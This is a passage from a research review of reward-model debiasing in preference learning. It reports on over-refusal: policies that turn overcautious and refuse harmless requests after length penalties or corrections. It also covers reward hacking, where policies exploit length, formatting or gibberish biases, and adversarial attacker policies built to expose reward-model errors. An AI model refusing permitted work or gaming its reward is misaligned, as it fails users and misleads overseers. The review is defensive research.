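Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that the debiasing had succeeded. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-evaluation above. Another twelve reported a better policy but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect of their correction on a policy's true reward. None of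 the 30 measured how confident the trained policy was, even though a length penalty discourages hedging.

The twelve include Shen and colleagues' product of experts, and human judges preferred its policy to the ordinary one. A developer who only wants a better policy may be content with that evidence, since a method that isn't certified hasn't necessarily failed. But results of this kind don't always carry over to a new setting. ODIN's policies did well in its own tests at matched length. When Bu and colleagues re-implemented the method on WebGPT, its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. Kim and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% with ODIN and 19.0% with an ordinary reward model, but their ODIN policy was also worse than the model it started from, so their re-implementation may have failed.

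Some of the surveyed works did track a second feature. Srivastava and colleagues (2026), for example, counted refusals of harmless requests under best-of-N selection. At every N tested, the refusal rate was between 0.1 and 0.7 points higher with the corrected reward model than with the uncorrected one. A table of accuracies would not have shown this small side effect.

### How well do benchmarks predict the policy?

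The theorem doesn't establish how often benchmark scores mislead in practice. In an early example recounted by Lamparth and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained policies with four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the policy with the lowest average score, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best policy. But the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, each came from a single run, and the policies trained with the larger reward models had a weaker KL penalty.

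Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic test that Lamparth and colleagues found, and its results are more encouraging. They trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. However, reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different policies, and refinements such as adding more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

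*RewardBench 2* is designed to predict downstream performance better. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, and in most categories the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. In another category, questions have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model loses points if its scores for the correct answers differ by more than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. *RewardBench 2* reports a strong correlation with best-of-N results and a "helpful signal" for PPO. It also reports that PPO can do much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model isn't always the best choice. This is the dependence on the reference policy that the theorem describes.

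Independent checks of whether benchmark rankings predict the results of best-of-N selection are small. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, reported a rank correlation with those results of 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for PRMB itself. The reported p-values imply that only nine reward models were tested, too few to distinguish the two correlations. The paper also used a crude measure of quality, similarity to a counsellor's reference response.

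*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users. Its own benchmark had the highest rank correlations, at 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. The other two benchmarks' correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The exact values suggest that the paper compared six reward models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be chance.

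Other recent work compares particular reward models instead of whole rankings. *R-Align* (2026) used two generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of just outputting a number. The two had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks, and each was used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges trained to reason before their verdict with judges trained to give only the verdict. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests but weren't generally better for training policies. The paper draws no firm conclusion about the cause, because the two groups were also trained with different methods, and the gold model that rated the policies may itself become less reliable on unusual responses.

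*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls RewardBench a useful proxy but found that higher scores on it didn't necessarily lead to better chat performance. Length bias can be one reason for this mismatch. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The choice of reward model changed results by about 3% on a maths competition and less than 1% on programming.

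These studies suggest that benchmarks can separate good reward models from poor ones but are much less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. This is a particular problem for debiasing, because a reward model and its debiased version often differ in accuracy by only a point or two. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), benchmark accuracy may also be misleading when the prompts used in policy training differ substantially from the benchmark's.

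### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests are still worth running. Scoring a few thousand responses takes little compute compared with training a policy, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. Results from policy training vary much more, and the length-penalty experiment had a wide confidence interval even with four runs per setting.

A fixed test can also expose a plainly biased reward model. RM-Bench, perhaps the closest counterpart to HANS, includes pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive length or formatting. Its top-ranked reward model was right on 89.0% of pairs when the better response had the more attractive style, but on only 46.6% when the worse response did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who sees such a result has good reason to fix the reward model before training a policy with it.

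A bad result on a fixed test is therefore more informative than a good one. It points to a specific fault, whereas a disappointing policy could result from the reward model, the training settings or bad luck. A bad result still isn't conclusive, because a policy may never learn to exploit that particular bias.

### A practical protocol

Lamparth and colleagues turn their theorems into recommendations for anyone who proposes a correction. In outline, a test would go like this:

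1. Measure the correlation between score and length within prompts, and the spread of the scores, before and after the correction.
2. Choose at least two reference policies from different model families. Optimize each against the original and the corrected reward model, using best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning.
3. Compare the resulting responses on length, confidence and sycophancy, and on any other feature that the correction might affect.
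4. Estimate the true reward with answer keys or with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
5. If quality has fallen, repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction.

The last step is meant to separate two causes of overcorrection. If some weaker correction beats the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed real information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend keeping β fixed during this test, but then a change in the scale of the scores can make the results misleading.

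In the earlier example with content and padding, the reward was c + 0.5p, and the full correction subtracted 0.75 times the length. Applying two thirds of that correction leaves 0.5c, which ranks every response correctly. But at a fixed β, the policy gains only half as much content as with the original reward, so the better reward model looks worse. If we first rescale the scores to their original spread, the two-thirds correction gives 12% more content than the original reward, and the full correction gives 21% less. The test then correctly shows that the full correction was too strong. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a rescaled correction elsewhere, and it makes sense to use it here too.

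The protocol is feasible, but even two reference policies, two reward models and four random seeds require 16 training runs. Best-of-N selection takes less compute because both reward models can score the same responses, but it seldom finds rare flaws. Short runs also miss problems that appear late, such as the decline of the most strongly debiased policy in the frozen-critic study.

Neither the researchers covered in the survey nor Lamparth and colleagues have carried out the whole protocol. In their reinforcement learning experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tracked length, confidence and sycophancy but used only one reference policy. When they re-evaluated the two corrections, they again used one policy and tracked only length and quality.

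Tracking more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each comparison has a 5% chance of one and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 14% with three features and 64% with twenty. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms because they would rather not miss a substitution. Even a long list can leave out the feature that matters. After a length penalty, the policies of Miao and colleagues became overcautious and refused too much, but they could still have passed a check of length, confidence and sycophancy. Automated searches for biases can suggest more features, but researchers still have to measure those features in the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel".

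## Which debiasing methods take the policy's search into account?

Most debiasing methods correct a reward model once and then leave it unchanged while the policy trains. ODIN's two heads and training on ties both work this way. A threshold on the reward limits how much the policy can gain from an error without removing the error. Developers can prepare for errors they don't know about by combining several reward models, in the hope that the models don't all make the same mistake. They can also keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, which is more direct but takes more labels and compute.

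### Better corrections before policy training

Li and colleagues based their correction on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, whether or not the relationship is linear. During training, a small classifier learns to predict which of two responses is longer from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of them. The reward model's loss includes a penalty that grows when the classifier fits a pair's own length label better than labels taken from other pairs. Reducing the penalty requires removing information about length from the representation.

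The label records only which response is longer, not by how much, so the penalty can miss some length biases. In the earlier example, responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 1, 0 and 1. Among pairs of different lengths, the longer response scores a point higher in a third of cases, a point lower in a third and the same in the rest, so knowing which response is longer doesn't help predict the difference in score. A reward model with this bias could avoid the penalty, and a policy that usually writes 200 tokens could still gain by writing 300.

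The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468, but both policies still improved. After PPO, one policy averaged 66.2% on the nine benchmarks that Li and colleagues also used for the product of experts, compared with 63.3% when trained with the ordinary reward model. The other averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9%. Three benchmarks (trivia, reading comprehension and instruction following) account for almost 90% of the first policy's gain. On a set of difficult chat prompts, that policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 when trained with the ordinary reward model.

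Li and colleagues tested the same method against sycophancy and formatting only on fixed sets. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to some training responses, mostly preferred ones, and then to the worse response in each test pair. The correction raised accuracy on those pairs from 82.6% to 88.6%. When they also corrected for length, the two corrections interfered with each other a little. Accuracy on those pairs was 84.4%, and the length correction was slightly weaker. The reward model with both corrections still had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench.

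*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes PRISM, a method that corrects for several features at once. PRISM uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two responses are in features such as length, tone and sycophancy. The loss subtracts a small multiple of this similarity from the preferred response's lead in score, so pairs with similar features count for more in training. The multiple is at most 0.1, so the weight of a pair with tied scores rises from 0.5 to at most 0.525. A second term penalizes correlations between scores and features within a training batch, and it probably accounts for most of the debiasing. The features include helpfulness and creativity as rated by GPT-4o, which is odd because these are part of what a reward model should measure.

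On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but the reward model still relied heavily on style. It was right on 90.6% of pairs when the better response had the more attractive style, and on 46.9% when the worse response did. In policy tests, PRISM led to higher win rates than ODIN or an ordinary reward model, but these tests involved little search because they used best-of-8 selection and DPO on responses the starting model had already written.

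Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead of training a new one. The last layer computes the score from a long list of numbers, h. They average h over wordy correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and rescale the result to get a direction p of length 1. They then replace h with

h − (p · h)p

so that the score no longer depends on that direction. In the best-of-64 test on maths problems, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length within prompts from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. That is a harder search than best-of-8, but still not reinforcement learning.

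The projection worked less well on sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing an "agreement" direction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

### Reweighting the training pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) correct the data by estimating how each training pair affects results on the benchmark RM-Bench. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and record each copy's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench. If copies that do better on a pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench, giving that pair more weight should improve the benchmark result.

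To make the reward model rely less on style, the researchers use these covariances to calculate a weight for each of 74,508 pairs, then retrain the model. About 5% of the weights are negative, and for those pairs the researchers swap the preferred and rejected responses.

| RM-Bench pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Better response has the more attractive style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
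| Both responses have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Worse response has the more attractive style | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between the first and last rows shrank from 45 points to 17, while the score on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. But the target came from RM-Bench, which was also the test, so some improvement was to be expected. The gap disappeared on chat prompts, but on code the accuracy in the last row stayed at about 29%.

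As a side effect, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on requests that touch on safety but deserve an answer, when the better response had the more attractive style. Wang and colleagues traced most of the decline to a small group of training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. A length correction tends to discount such pairs because the longer response won, but they also train the reward model not to favour refusals. The policies of Miao and colleagues became overcautious after a length penalty, possibly for a similar reason. A more detailed target avoided some of the damage on RM-Bench but lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. All of these results come from fixed benchmarks.

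*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can in principle separate true preferences from spurious features. If the spurious feature is known, the method keeps only the hidden factors that are statistically independent of it. For length, that would discard any content that tends to make answers longer. If the feature is unknown, the theory relies on finding factors that every judge's preferences depend on. This works only if the judges share no spurious preference, which is doubtful because it is common to prefer longer answers.

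### A few hundred pairs can restore a bias

New training data may undo even a successful correction. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every response with bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one labeled as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind, counting ties as half. Each column comes from a separate set of reward models.

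| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. The effect may be large partly because the cleaned data contained no formatted responses. That data therefore taught the reward model neither to prefer formatting nor to ignore it, so it did not counteract the added pairs.

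Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on a reward model with both biases. In offline DPO, the reward model ranked responses that the starting policy had written before training. In iterative DPO and PPO, it scored new responses as the policy changed. Offline and iterative DPO used the same number of reward model queries, but iterative DPO ended with clearly more bold text and lists. After a third of its training, the iterative DPO policy already used about as much formatting as the offline policy did at the end. PPO also led to more formatting than offline DPO.

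This comparison comes close to directly measuring what the search adds, but iterative DPO also replaced the reference policy after each round, which let the policy move further from its starting point.

Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and noticeably weakened the reward model. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, for example, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by adapting ODIN's two heads, which brought the preference for each format close to 50% with little or no loss of accuracy in most categories. They had to adapt the method because so few responses contain bold text that many training batches had no correlation to measure. They tested these debiased reward models on fixed pairs and did not train new policies with them.

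Correcting other biases won't necessarily reduce formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues also tested an open reward model before and after another group retrained it to reduce several other biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. The policy can then train on the average score, on the lowest score, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes variants that need less compute. In some, the members share most of their parameters. Others average the members' weights into a single reward model, so scoring takes no extra compute. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarizes work from 2023 and 2024 as showing that ensembles can slow reward hacking but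 not prevent it.

Suppose three reward models overvalue length by 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015 points per token and otherwise give the same scores. Adding 1,000 unnecessary tokens to a response raises its scores by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. The average rises by 1 point, the same as with the middle model alone, but the lowest score rises by only 0.5 points, so using the lowest score helps. If all three models instead overvalue length by 0.001 points per token, the average and the lowest score both rise by 1 point. Using the lowest score then no longer helps, and neither does penalizing disagreement, because the three scores are identical.

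*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with an ensemble of n unbiased reward models, the policy's true reward approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble roughly halves the bound on the shortfall. But developers often train all the members from the same base model, which can give them the same flaws.

If the errors of any two ensemble members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the error variance only about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and no number of members can reduce it more than two independent ones would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement is "blind to an error shared by all judges".

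Newer experiments suggest that ensembles are useful only in some conditions. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data in different orders and compared their disagreement with a gold model's scores. The correlation was close to zero (−0.05) on ordinary responses but −0.70 on responses designed to fool one of the reward models. A penalty for disagreement may therefore add noise while the policy is near its starting point and become useful only once the policy writes unusual responses.

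Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds of retraining. When each model had 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to a single reward model trained on all the data so far.

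### New comparisons in every round

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses corrects the errors that the policy is currently finding. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold score in the first round became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy.

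Training on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size, but it took more compute, and the amount grew with each round. The fourth reward model was trained on four times as much data as the first.

Retraining the reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies' parameters led to steady improvement, but not enough to match a full restart. However, a full restart discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

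In every round, the gap between the distributions of proxy and gold scores grew again once the policy began producing responses unlike those in the latest data. New comparisons make the reward model more accurate on the kinds of responses the policy has already produced, but not necessarily on those it will produce with further training.

These experiments used small models, with 410 million parameters in the policy. They also assumed a reliable judge, because the gold model both supplied the labels and measured success. A real judge may have the same bias as the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, preferred the bold version in 89.5% of Zhang and colleagues' test pairs. If GPT-4 Turbo labelled each new round of comparisons, its labels could strengthen the reward model's preference for bold text, even if the comparisons closely matched the policy's current outputs.

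### Searching for the reward model's errors

Instead of waiting for the policy to find an error, Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy, the attacker, to look for one. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. This reward applies only if R₁ is above the starting policy's average for the prompt. Otherwise the attacker receives a lower reward. It therefore learns to write responses that the first reward model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

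Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the reward model had ranked a worse response above a better one in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled attacks. Training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced such errors only 18% to 24% of the time. Few developers would have thought to check for the flaws that the attacks found. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

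To fix the errors, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

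In tests with 8-billion-parameter models and AI judges, policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with Liu and colleagues' method, a strong competitor that adds responses to other prompts. In a simulated test with a gold model, the policy's best quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality didn't collapse afterwards, which matters because a developer without a gold model can't easily tell when to stop training. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed (83.3% to 84.0%), so anyone relying on a fixed test would have missed most of the improvement.

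Two adversarial rounds tripled the compute, from 224 GPU hours for an ordinary run to 672. The ordinary run included 32 hours for the reward model. Each adversarial round added 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model.

The attack can also miss errors that both reward models share. If each adds 0.001 points per token and λ is 10, an extra token changes the attacker's reward by 0.001 − 0.01, or −0.009, so the attacker learns to avoid long responses instead of exposing the bias. In the simulated test, though, responses from policies trained on the hardened reward model grew little in length. It isn't clear why, but the two reward models may have differed enough in their length bias for the attacker to exploit it. A safer design would attack each known bias directly and use the general search for unknown ones.

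NLI researchers also collected adversarial data in rounds. For the dataset Adversarial NLI, published in 2020, people wrote hypotheses that the current model misclassified, and the researchers trained a stronger model with the new examples after each of three rounds. Other people checked the labels and could appeal to the meaning of entailment when a case was unclear. Bukharin and colleagues instead label their pairs automatically, assuming that a response is bad if the second reward model gives it a very low score. The people writing NLI hypotheses stopped after the third round, leaving a fixed test set, whereas policy training keeps searching for a reward model's errors after the last round of corrections.
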